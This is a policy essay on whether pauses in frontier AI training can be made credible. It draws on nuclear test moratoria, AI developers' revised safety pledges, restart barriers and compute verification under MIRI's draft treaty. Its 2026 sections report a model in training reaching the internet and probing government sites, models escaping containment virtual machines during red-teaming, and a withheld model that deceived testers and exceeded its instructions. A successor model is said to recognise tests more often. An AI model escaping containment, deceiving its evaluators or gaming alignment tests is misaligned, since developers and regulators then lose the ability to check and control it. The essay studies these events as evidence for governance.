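According to Patell and Guest, a rival has to believe both that the other side's known AI systems comply with the promise and that the other side has no secret ones. The second is especially hard to establish, because inspectors might have to track large amounts of compute across a whole country to rule out secret data centres.

A state may refuse that much access even if it has nothing to hide. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. For some weapons, no level of monitoring does both. Their cases include Iraq after the Gulf War and the superpowers during the Cold War. Vaynman writes in the Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms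 Control* that the information inspectors need can also reveal targets or other military capabilities.

An AI developer faces the same choice. To prove that it is not training a new model, it might have to show inspectors where its chips are and what they are running. A hostile state could use the locations to plan an attack, and records of what the chips have run to copy the developer's methods. If the developer shows only its electricity bills, it reveals less, but the inspectors may not be able to tell whether it is training a new model or running existing ones for customers.

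*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains that this problem is worse when inspectors can't easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when armed forces and civilian industry both use it widely. AI meets both conditions, because the same chips can train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions, and a great many organisations use them. Inspectors would therefore need to look closely at many sites, each with secrets to protect.

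### Leverage from being close to the limit

A short breakout time can be an advantage in negotiations. *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe, 2017) studies countries that had some ability to build a bomb and used it to win concessions from the United States. Japan threatened to keep an unrestricted civilian nuclear program while it was seeking the return of Okinawa. South Korea tried to acquire the means to make plutonium in the early 1970s to stop American troops from leaving, and North Korea threatened in the early 1990s to make plutonium for weapons unless it received energy aid.

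Each country had to persuade the United States that it would build a bomb if its demands were refused and that it wouldn't if they were met. As a country gets closer to a bomb, its threat becomes more believable, but it has to do more to make its promise believable. Volpe finds that countries bargain best in a "sweet spot" between too little capacity and too much, which roughly coincides with being able to produce the material for a bomb. His 2023 book, *Leveraging Latency*, also covers West Germany and Iran, according to New Books Network's summary. The strategy still often goes wrong. Fuhrmann (2026), who studies countries that try to deter attacks by being able to build a bomb, calls their path "rocky and uncertain".

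A paused developer that could restart in two weeks is in a similar position. It can credibly threaten to resume competing unless a rival joins the pause, but it will find it harder to convince the rival that it will stay paused afterward. A slower restart would make that promise more credible but weaken the threat, which is also needed to deter breaches. Nobody has worked out what restart time would best balance the two for AI. The workable range may be narrow, because a developer that keeps all its equipment is well past the stage at which Volpe's countries bargained most effectively.

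### Building trust in small steps

Rivals who don't trust each other with a long pause could start with a short one. Schelling imagines two people who would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did. Whoever pays first might get cheated, so neither pays. If they split the money into many small contributions and take turns, neither risks more than one contribution. Kydd (2000), in *Overcoming Mistrust*, modeled this idea formally and found that small cooperative gestures at the start can overcome mistrust, even among people who care only about themselves.

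Two developers could also take turns pausing large training runs for two weeks and letting an auditor check. If either refused, the other would have lost two weeks.

Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe a disagreement among scholars about how often such gestures can work between states. Offensive realists hold that states have to assume the worst about each other, so even peaceful ones end up competing. Their critics reply that a peaceful state should always be able to find a gesture that gives up enough to be credible but not so much that it is too risky to make.

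For AI, that range could be hard to hit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a sincere developer always completes a two-week pause and an opportunist completes it 95 per cent of the time. One pause would raise a rival's belief that the developer is sincere from 50 to only 51 per cent. The developer would need to complete 22 pauses, or 44 weeks in total, to raise it to 75 per cent. Longer or more expensive steps would provide better evidence, but whoever went first would also lose more if the other side failed to follow.

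An opportunist might also complete all the small steps to cheat on a large one. Schelling's answer is to keep the steps small until the end. With AI, though, more chips or a sudden improvement in methods could make cheating at step 20 far more rewarding than cheating at step 1.

### Rival firms, rival states and investors

In 2023, *Decoding Intentions*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the four kinds of cost to AI. The paper counts public commitments to test models as tied hands, licensing requirements as sunk costs, and investment in models that are easier to interpret as a reducible cost. Its examples of instalment costs include long-term verification and tools that account for chip use in data centres. Chip accounting would be especially useful in a pause, because a developer would keep paying for it and inspectors could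 use it to look for hidden work.

One of the study's three cases was the release of language models. Anthropic had held back its Claude chatbot until another company released a similar product, and the study interpreted the lost time as an instalment cost that showed Anthropic was willing to avoid a rush. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, and a year later it was advertising Claude 3 Opus as better than its competitors' models. The delay was evidence about one release, but a rival would have been wrong to take it as a lasting promise to stay behind the frontier.

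CSET also found that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that some audiences may misread a signal. A paused developer has at least three audiences, who want to know different things.

A rival firm mostly wants to know how long it has before the developer resumes. It knows the business and can guess whether the developer was short of chips, and it may hear from job applicants whether the training team is still busy. It also has a commercial reason to doubt the pause, since a developer that is ahead might hope to persuade regulators to hold everyone else back. Even a rival that believes the pause may respond by taking the developer's customers.

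A rival state is more concerned with what the developer's government could do. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go. Those military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A pause by one firm will do little to reassure a government that thinks this way if other firms in the same country continue. It might suspect that the firm has moved its staff to secret military work. It would probably need evidence from the American government as well as from the firm.

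The rival may not need to be certain, though. Patell and Guest think reassurance is more feasible if the rival already doubts that AI will give anyone a decisive advantage, or that the leader would abuse one. The leader then only needs to reduce the rival's fear enough to prevent a drastic response until the rival has had time to catch up or negotiate.

Investors are paying for the idle chips, so they may want the opposite assurance, that the developer can soon start earning from new models. If its chief executive tells them that it could be back at full speed in two weeks, rivals will hear this too. If the developer tells rivals that it has made a quick restart impossible, its shares may fall. That would at least show rivals that the pause is expensive, but it could also lead investors to press for an early restart, which would make the promise less believable. CSET notes that signals sent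 at once can reinforce or contradict each other, and that governments and companies are more credible when their messages agree.

### Protection for whoever pauses first

So far, being able to undo a pause quickly has mostly been a reason to doubt it. But it also protects whoever pauses first, and without that protection there might be no pause.

The payoffs in Gan's example show how much the ability to restart matters. An open race is worth 1.0 to each side and a joint pause 2.5, while a side that waits as the other advances gets 0.6. Suppose a leader is considering pausing first but doesn't know whether its rival will follow. If the leader could never restart, it should pause only if it thinks the rival is more than 21 per cent likely to follow. If it can restart as soon as the rival refuses, it loses only a little time and returns to the race with a payoff of, say, 0.9. It should then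 pause if it thinks the chance is above about 6 per cent.

A leader that distrusts its rival might accept odds of 6 per cent but reject odds of 21 per cent. But the protection covers only a refusal the leader can see. If the rival pretends to join and carries on in secret, the leader could still end up with 0.6 unless inspectors find out in time.

The rival is similarly protected because it can stop its own large training runs for a few weeks, watch the leader, and restart if the leader does. Each side can therefore take a first step without believing that the other will stay paused for long.

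## Check how easily reversed restraint has held under pressure

Governments and AI developers have made easily reversed promises before, and a rival can use their record to judge a new promise. The best-documented cases are halts in nuclear testing. A government that stops testing but keeps its laboratories, weapon designers and test sites is in much the same position as a developer that stops training but keeps its chips. AI developers have a shorter record, which consists mostly of written policies and, since the summer of 2026, a few halts.

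### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting nuclear tests on its own. It had just finished a large series of tests, so it gave up little by stopping. The announcement put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive. In August President Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union did the same. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in the first days of November, but Eisenhower kept to the halt, and the Soviet tests then stopped. Britain also stopped testing, and all three countries did so without a treaty or inspectors.

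The American and Soviet promises not to test became looser over time. The United States extended its commitment to the end of 1959 and then let it lapse, promising only to give public notice before it tested again, according to Sonicbomb's *Operation Nougat*. A few days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, pledged not to test unless Western countries did. France, which had never joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960 and three more by April 1961, giving Khrushchev an excuse to resume testing at any time. According to a Project Syndicate commentary published 50 years later, the moratorium was fragile from the beginning because the nuclear weapons establishments pushed hard to resume testing.

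On 10 July 1961, as tension over Berlin rose, Khrushchev told his weapons scientists to prepare new tests. The physicist Andrei Sakharov objected, and Khrushchev overruled him. The public learned of the decision on 31 August, and the first test took place the next day. The Soviet Union carried out about 50 tests in roughly two months, including the largest explosion anyone has ever set off. It must have done much of the preparation while the moratorium was still in force.

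| Date | Event | Days after the Soviet announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 1961 | Khrushchev announces that tests will resume | 0 |
| 1 September | First Soviet test | 1 |
| 5 September | President Kennedy orders underground tests | 5 |
| 15 September | First American underground test | 15 |
| 25 April 1962 | First American test in the atmosphere | 237 |

Kennedy's government had no response ready. According to the *White House Statement on Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the government recalled its negotiator from the test-ban talks in Geneva and now had to decide what American interests required. In *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*, issued five days after the Soviet announcement, Kennedy (1961) ordered tests that would produce no fallout. He kept his offer to ban all tests that produced fallout open for four more days.

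The United States could resume testing within two weeks because it still had its test site in Nevada. But it could test only low yields there, partly because of fallout, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website. Larger tests had to take place in the Pacific, where the United States had dismantled most of its equipment after 1958, and they took almost eight months to start. An estimate of "two weeks to resume testing" would have been correct but misleading about how soon the United States could match the Soviet test series.

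American officials concluded they should not repeat the arrangement. In October 1961 Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote to the secretary of state to oppose another uncontrolled moratorium, according to *October 1961*, a US State Department list of documents from that month. A panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe found that the Soviet Union was catching up in many areas of weapons development. Time reported early in 1962 that Kennedy now wanted inspectors to look for preparations as well as tests, but he did not get the inspectors. The treaty the three countries signed in 1963 let underground tests continue and banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

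### The Soviet moratorium of 1985 to 1987

Mikhail Gorbachev tried again on his own, halting Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He offered to continue the halt beyond the end of the year if the United States joined, but President Reagan refused. Reagan's officials argued that the United States needed tests to develop weapons and keep them reliable, and that the Soviet Union had hurried through its tests before stopping. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times anyway, while the United States carried out more than 20 tests.

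On 18 December 1986 the Soviet government said it would resume nuclear testing after the first American test of the new year. The United States tested publicly on 3 February 1987, and the Soviet Union followed on 26 February. The moratorium had lasted almost 19 months, and observers had 70 days' notice of its end, compared with one day in 1961.

Although the moratorium did not persuade the United States to stop testing, it brought some new openness. In July 1986, American scientists from a private environmental group set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Until then, the Soviet government had resisted such monitoring on its territory.

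### Why the present halts have lasted

The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990, and Gorbachev declared a one-year moratorium in October 1991 that Russia then extended. The US Congress imposed a nine-month halt in 1992, and President Clinton prolonged it. Both countries signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the treaty has never come into force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The two halts have lasted more than three decades, even though France, China, India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested in that time.

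Neither the United States nor Russia would find it especially hard to resume nuclear testing. Ritchie reports that the United States would need months for a simple test and years for a more useful one. Russia may be quicker, since the head of its Arctic test site said in 2024 that the site was ready to resume testing at any moment.

The United States has other reasons not to resume testing. It has carried out more than 1,000 tests and China about 45, so if everyone resumed, China would probably learn more. American laboratories spend billions of dollars a year on computer simulations and experiments that provide much of the information that tests used to. An international network of about 300 monitoring stations would very probably detect any large test, so neither country could expect to gain much by resuming in secret.

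The testing halts have come under more strain. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, though his energy secretary then said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Within a week President Putin told his officials to draft proposals for possible test preparations. In February 2026 an American official accused China of a secret low-yield test in 2020, which China denied. Such accusations are hard to settle because the monitoring network can miss very small explosions. Neither the United States nor Russia is known to have broken its halt.

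### Pledges that developers rewrote

An AI developer can end a written pledge by publishing a new document. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023, set safety levels that models had to meet as they became more capable. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the policy's wording, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic would temporarily pause training "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures".

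Later revisions made the commitment easier to escape. The 2023 policy allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe. The October 2024 version added that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. In May 2025, eight days before it first applied its third safety level to a model, Anthropic dropped the requirement that the level's security prevent theft by sophisticated insiders.

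Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on 24 February 2026, and the new policy took effect the same day. The commitment had lasted 29 months, and Anthropic appears never to have announced a pause under it. Firstpost reported that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In its own announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

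Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) provides for regular risk reports with outside reviewers and separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It still allows for a delay, but under narrower conditions, which require Anthropic to be leading the field and to judge the risk of catastrophe significant. Anthropic has since revised the policy several times. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

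According to thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. That conclusion goes too far, because nine months later Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks, though no commitment obviously required it. A rival that relied on the written policy would have expected too much restraint from Anthropic before February and too little in November.

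OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, explicitly lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly disclose the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The provision resembles Khrushchev's pledge of 1960, since both make one party's restraint depend on what others do. The least careful developer could therefore loosen the safeguards of every developer whose policy has such a clause. OpenAI does not seem to have announced any use of the provision.

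Google's pledge lasted longer, at six years and eight months. In June 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project, the company said it would not design or deploy AI for weapons. It removed the pledge in February 2025. Two of its executives justified the change by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Customers and employees had no formal say in the change and no advance notice of it.

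The best-known call for a pause didn't test whether restraint would hold, because no leading laboratory announced that it would comply. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and asked governments to impose one if the laboratories didn't act. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who had registered the company that became xAI about two weeks earlier. Sam Altman said that April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he was describing the company's existing plans.

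### OpenAI's halts of 2026

OpenAI went further in the summer of 2026 and halted planned reinforcement learning for two weeks. It did so after the attack on Hugging Face and the discovery that its Astra model might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* that OpenAI used the time to expand its monitoring, which now uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors. OpenAI has kept up this monitoring since the halt ended, so the halt seems to have had a lasting effect.

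But outsiders could not have monitored the halt as it happened. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the two-week halt on 18 August, after resuming some of the work, and did not answer when asked when the slowdown had begun. Liu (2026), writing in Chinese for the business outlet Yicai, reported that some internet users suspected laboratories could use safety pauses to explain away training runs that were going badly. Outsiders would find it hard to tell such an excuse from a real safety pause. Liu also noted that OpenAI's investors were disappointed that its revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's, a pressure that makes the halt more impressive if it was sincere.

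OpenAI had also promised in early August to slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards for release. It announced GPT-6 Astra two days later. The slowdown lasted less than four weeks, and OpenAI itself decided which safeguards were sufficient.

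OpenAI stopped training again in September, after a model in training used a badly configured server to reach the internet. It paused its most advanced training for 11 days, until 1 October (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*). OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). That same week, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

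When training resumed, OpenAI's models used a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. OpenAI also had teams of its strongest models attack the new defences. Some escaped from the small virtual machines meant to contain them, and OpenAI sent fixes to the makers of the software. This is reasonable evidence that the company used the halt to improve security, but weaker evidence that training was safe to resume, because nobody outside OpenAI had to agree that the condition had been met.

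Published accounts disagree on the dates. Constantin puts the incident on 20 September, which fits a halt of 11 days. Condon reports that OpenAI decided to stop on 25 September, which would make the halt about six days. A Reuters report carried by KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, puts the incident on 2 September. OpenAI gave its full account on 23 October, 22 days after it resumed. A rival that waited for that account before restarting its own training would have lost three weeks.

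### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). In alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, it was more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions.

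Scrapping Astra 6.1 had downsides for OpenAI. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points out that some users promised to switch to Anthropic, and that the news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer event. He doubts that it was a publicity stunt, partly because investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. His main objection is that OpenAI made the decision alone. He thinks governments should decide whether a model is safe enough to release, since a less careful company could have released the model despite the same test results.

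OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, at most seven or eight weeks after shelving GPT-6.1. OpenAI reported that the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It also showed more signs of recognizing tests, which makes a good score less reassuring.

The episode shows that a leading developer will give up a launch, at some commercial cost, because of its own safety tests. It says much less about whether the developer would keep a promise to stop training:

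- **OpenAI kept developing the model.** It said it would use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, so its researchers lost little of their work. In a training halt, they would have lost the time as well.
- **It had something else to sell.** GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for less than a month. Britain's AI Security Institute reported on the same day that this model had carried out more unsanctioned attacks in simulations than earlier OpenAI models, and OpenAI went on selling it.
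- **Anyone could check.** Customers would notice at once if OpenAI started selling GPT-6.1 Astra. They can't see what its chips are training.

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it also halted its most advanced training, but it did so for a separate reason, the security incident. OpenAI resumed that training three days after the announcement and kept the model shelved.

### Reading the record

| Restraint | Cost of resuming | Provocation | Warning given | Time held | Cause of the end |
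|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Low for small tests, higher for large ones | Berlin crisis, French tests | 1 day | 34 months | Khrushchev chose to test |
| Soviet tests, 1985–87 | Low | More than 20 American tests | 70 days | Almost 19 months | The United States didn't join |
| American and Russian tests since the 1990s | Moderate | Tests by five other countries | – | 34 and 36 years | Still in force |
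| Anthropic's commitment to pause | A new document | Competition, little regulation | None | 29 months | Anthropic rewrote its policy |
| Google's pledge on weapons | A new document | Competition between countries | None | 80 months | Google rewrote its principles |
| OpenAI's summer halt | Low | Investors, rivals | None | 2 weeks | OpenAI judged it safe to resume |
| OpenAI's September halt | Low | Rivals, an unsupportive president | A condition, but no date | 11 days by most accounts | OpenAI judged it safe to resume |
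| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Very low | Customers threatening to leave | – | Never released | OpenAI replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra |

The restraints in the table were mostly easy to undo, yet they lasted from 11 days to 36 years. Ease of reversal alone is therefore a poor guide to how long a restraint will last. North Korea's freeze held for eight years although its reactor could run again within two months. There was no rush to break the biologists' halts, which ended once scientists or officials had agreed on rules.

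The expected gain from resuming seems to matter more. The United States has learned most of what it needs from nuclear tests. The Soviet Union still had much to learn in 1961, and it began its largest test series up to then the day after it announced the end of the moratorium. AI developers are much closer to the Soviet position, because they expect their next models to be their most valuable yet. So the present halt in nuclear testing, the most encouraging case in the table, is probably the least relevant to AI.

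The sample is also small and lopsided. Three of the eight cases involve one company in one year, and another three involve the two superpowers. The sample would not include unannounced decisions, such as a developer cancelling a dangerous training run or resuming one it had promised to stop. The summer halt at OpenAI nearly went unnoticed in this way.

Most of the promises also had no independent check. Seismometers could confirm that the Soviet Union had stopped nuclear testing in 1985, but nobody outside OpenAI could confirm that it had stopped training in 2026. Two outside AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, did test OpenAI's security. They reported new weaknesses in its internal systems the day before it published its account of the September halt, but they had tested the monitoring as it stood in July.

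Judging by these cases, a short halt after a specific failure, with a stated condition for resuming, has a fair chance of lasting until the developer thinks the condition has been met. A rival should give much less weight to an open-ended pledge about what a company will do in a future emergency, because the company can rewrite the pledge before the emergency comes. A rival should also ask what the other side could prepare without breaking its promise, since only seven weeks passed between Khrushchev's order and the first explosion.

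## Make the pause harder to undo

A restart barrier is any arrangement that makes resuming slower, more expensive, more visible or dependent on someone else's consent. A developer can accept one to make its pause more believable, or a government can impose one. The weakest barriers put money or legal permission at risk, and the strongest take away things the developer needs to train a model.

### Money, law and outside consent

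A developer could promise in public to stay paused until a certain date and deposit money with a third party, who would keep it if the developer restarted early. The developer would still have all its chips, so the pledge would make restarting more expensive but no slower. The deposit would have to be very large to matter. Leaving a one-gigawatt data centre idle wastes about $625 million a month, so a developer would lose more in two idle months than by forfeiting $1 billion. The third party could also release the developer from the pledge, as in Schelling's example of the house buyer's bet. And someone would have to establish that the developer had restarted, which is difficult if outsiders can't see what the chips are doing.

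A law can forbid large training runs unless a regulator grants a licence. Firms would then have to wait for the regulator to decide, which could take weeks, or for the legislature to repeal the law, which could take months. Some firms might move their work abroad instead. A more basic weakness is that a law restrains firms better than it restrains the government that wrote it, which could grant a licence overnight if it wanted stronger models. A treaty makes this harder because the government would also have to break or leave the treaty.

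Countries could go further and give an outside body a veto over resuming, so that the delay lasts as long as the body refuses. But the owner still has the chips and can ignore the refusal. North Korea expelled its inspectors at the end of 2002 and had its reactor running again within two months. Ignoring a veto would therefore give rivals a clear warning, but it may not give them much extra time. The body could also be too divided to approve a restart that a country needs to respond to someone else's breach.

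### Control of chips and weights

Governments could require owners to keep their chips at declared sites, where inspectors count them and check their use. Owners would still have working chips, so this would add little to the restart time unless engineers also removed the fast links between chips. But rivals would learn of a restart sooner and know which sites to disable. The host government could end the arrangement by expelling the inspectors. It would also fail if the inventory were incomplete, as Syria's list of chemical weapons was.

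A stronger version uses chips that stop working unless several parties keep renewing their permission. A country that left the agreement would keep its machines but could not use them once the last permission expired. It would need new chips, which might take half a year to arrive if anyone would sell them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, cites an estimate that mechanisms secure enough for use between wary states would take two to five years to develop. MIRI's researchers think fitting them to existing chips would take another one to two years. Each party could also misuse its power to withhold permission, for example during a trade dispute.

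If a developer erases a finished model's weights, nobody can recover the model without training it again. A developer that had already pretrained its next model would lose about 16 weeks, and less each year as training methods improve. Under shared custody, the parties would instead encrypt the only copy and divide the key among themselves, so they could recover the model within hours if they all agreed. Both methods fail if another copy survives, and neither affects models that people have already downloaded.

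The strongest barrier is to scrap chips and limit how many new ones factories may make. A government that later lifted the limit would still be without the scrapped chips. MIRI's researchers think that if the world had shut down both its chips and the chip industry, a country might need a decade or more to build what it needed. A new factory for the most advanced chips takes only four to five years to build, but the country would also have to replace the factory's suppliers. The barrier would weaken if better methods let someone train a dangerous model on the few chips that remained.

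### From two weeks to more than a year

The example below follows a developer with 100,000 chips as governments add one barrier after another. The two-week restart, the half-year wait for new chips and the four to five years for a chip factory come from earlier estimates, and the other times are invented.

| Barrier added | Restart with permission | Restart without permission |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
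| Deposit that the developer can forfeit | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Licence, with an 8-week review | 8 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Consent of an outside body, which takes 12 more weeks | 20 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Monitored sites, with fast links that take 13 weeks to refit | 34 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Chips that need renewed permission | 34 weeks | 27 weeks, if someone sells it new chips |
| Erased weights | 34 weeks | 27 weeks, if someone sells it new chips |
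| Scrapped chips, with purchases limited to 20,000 a quarter | 86 weeks | Over 4 years, if it has to build a chip factory |

If restarting requires permission, the developer prepares its team while it waits, then refits the links and spends a week testing the cluster. In the last row, it waits 20 weeks for permission and 65 weeks for its 100,000 chips. Erasing the weights can delay the next model, but it doesn't change the restart time, since staff could return to their old pace of research without the weights.

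The deposit, licence and outside consent don't slow a developer that ignores the rules. A government can send the police to stop a firm, but if the government itself decides to restart, only the barriers that affect the hardware will delay it.

The middle column matters because a country that has kept its promise may need to restart in response to a breach. In Gan's model, a leader that needed 18 weeks to restart could support an agreement only until about month 3. A 20-week approval process would have a similar effect. Negotiators could avoid this by agreeing that the approval requirement ends as soon as inspectors confirm a breach. The compliant country would then restart in two weeks if its links were still in place, or in about 15 weeks if engineers had removed them.

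Chips that need renewed permission to keep running could work particularly well here, because they could delay a country that cheats by half a year while hardly delaying the honest one. But the cheating country must lose its say over the honest country's chips. If both countries must approve every renewal, the cheating country can retaliate by refusing to renew its rival's chips.

### MIRI's draft agreement

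MIRI published its draft agreement in November 2025. Its main aim is to stop training that could lead to superintelligence. It combines legal limits on the number of calculations in a training run with outside consent and monitored sites. The United States and China would sit on an executive council, and either could veto a change to the rules.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ calculations | Banned |
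| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approved methods and the written consent of American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Less than 10²² | Allowed without approval |
| Further training of an older model, more than 10²³ | Banned |

The highest limit is about a third of the compute DeepSeek used to train V3, so it was already below the frontier in 2025. MIRI chose a low figure partly to leave a margin for better training methods. The agreement's technical staff could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

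Within 120 days, each country would have to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Large data centres could stay where they are, and owners of smaller groups could use their chips remotely after moving them. Governments would have to give two weeks' notice before anyone moved the chips again.

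The limits on chips and training reinforce each other. Someone with 16 H100s outside the system would need about a week for a run of 10²² calculations and two years for one of 10²⁴. But training methods keep improving. At the rate MIRI assumes, a model that takes those chips two years to train today would take eight months if training began a year from now, and less than three months if it began a year after that.

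This is the main reason the draft also restricts research. It would ban or monitor work on more efficient ways to train general-purpose models, on training across scattered sites, and on better AI chips. Research on specialised uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. MIRI estimates that the leading developers have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to follow many of them. The research restrictions are probably the hardest part of the agreement to check, since a small group could make progress without a large data centre.

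A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender its large groups of chips and its equipment for making more, or make them unusable. If it complied, it would need years to restart. But a country leaving to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply, so the rule depends on other countries being willing to enforce it.

MIRI considered scrapping all AI chips, which would give other countries far longer to respond to a breach. It decided the extra time was not clearly worth losing the use of existing models, because it thinks inspectors can track chips and check what they are used for. The council could still limit chip production to prevent a country from stockpiling chips and then leaving.

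### What inspectors would check

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) identifies compute as one of the most promising things to check, because developers can't build frontier models without it. Inspectors can track the hardware as it moves, or engineers can redesign it to be easier to monitor.

Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would begin with existing chips, comparing owners' declarations with manufacturers' sales records, electricity use and satellite images. The largest data centres are hard to hide, and MIRI thinks governments could locate them within days or weeks. Bringing smaller groups of chips together would take longer, partly because some sites would need more space.

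New chips should be easier to track because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory to a declared site. They would count a scrapped chip as working until they had certified its destruction.

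Inspectors would also check whether chips were training a new model or running an existing one. Training requires much more traffic between chips, so they could measure that traffic as well as power use and heat. Operators would declare what they were running, and inspectors could repeat some of the work to see whether the results matched. If inspectors still couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off.

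The draft allows up to 20 special inspections of suspicious sites a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. The council must approve each one unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Both would therefore still rely on their intelligence services and on whistleblowers, whom other countries would offer asylum.

Checking becomes harder as the world's stock of chips grows. To rule out a secret project with the equivalent of 500,000 H100s, inspectors must account for 99.75 per cent of all chips if the world has 200 million, and 99.975 per cent if it has two billion. Tracking every new chip from the factory would make this easier, because most of the uncertainty would then concern older chips. A secret project of a fixed size would also fall further behind the monitored ones as the stock grows.

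But inspectors need the equipment and training to do all this. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the AI Futures Project's Plan A aims to have about 99 per cent of the world's AI compute under inspection in roughly three years. The project itself judged that some of the core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring had not started or was behind schedule. Limiting the number of new chips would give inspectors less to check while they caught up.

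### How Plan A makes progress reversible

The AI Futures Project released Plan A in July 2026. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen describes a slowdown that would spread AI development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. The plan would hold back improvements in training methods but let countries keep building data centres. With more compute, developers could use safer but less efficient methods, such as having models reason in words people can read.

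But this would also create a huge compute overhang if the deal collapsed. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, compute in the plan grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make runaway AI self-improvement about five times faster. Self-improvement that would have taken a year before the deal could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

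The plan is designed so that the new compute doesn't outlast the deal. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the United States. Each country's chips would also need regular coded messages from the other country to keep running. If one country broke the deal, the other could stop sending the messages and destroy the data centres.

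The locations are meant to make a battle over the data centres unlikely. The United States couldn't defend a site in Mongolia against China for long, but it could wreck the equipment before leaving, so China would gain nothing by seizing it. If the site were in Texas, China might have to bomb American territory to destroy it and would be more likely to hold back.

Each country would also keep a reserve of chips that the other could not destroy. The reserves would be divided in the same proportions as the world's compute before the deal.

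| | Share of compute in 2040, with the deal in force | Share of the reserve stocks |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 80% |
| China | 20% | 8% |
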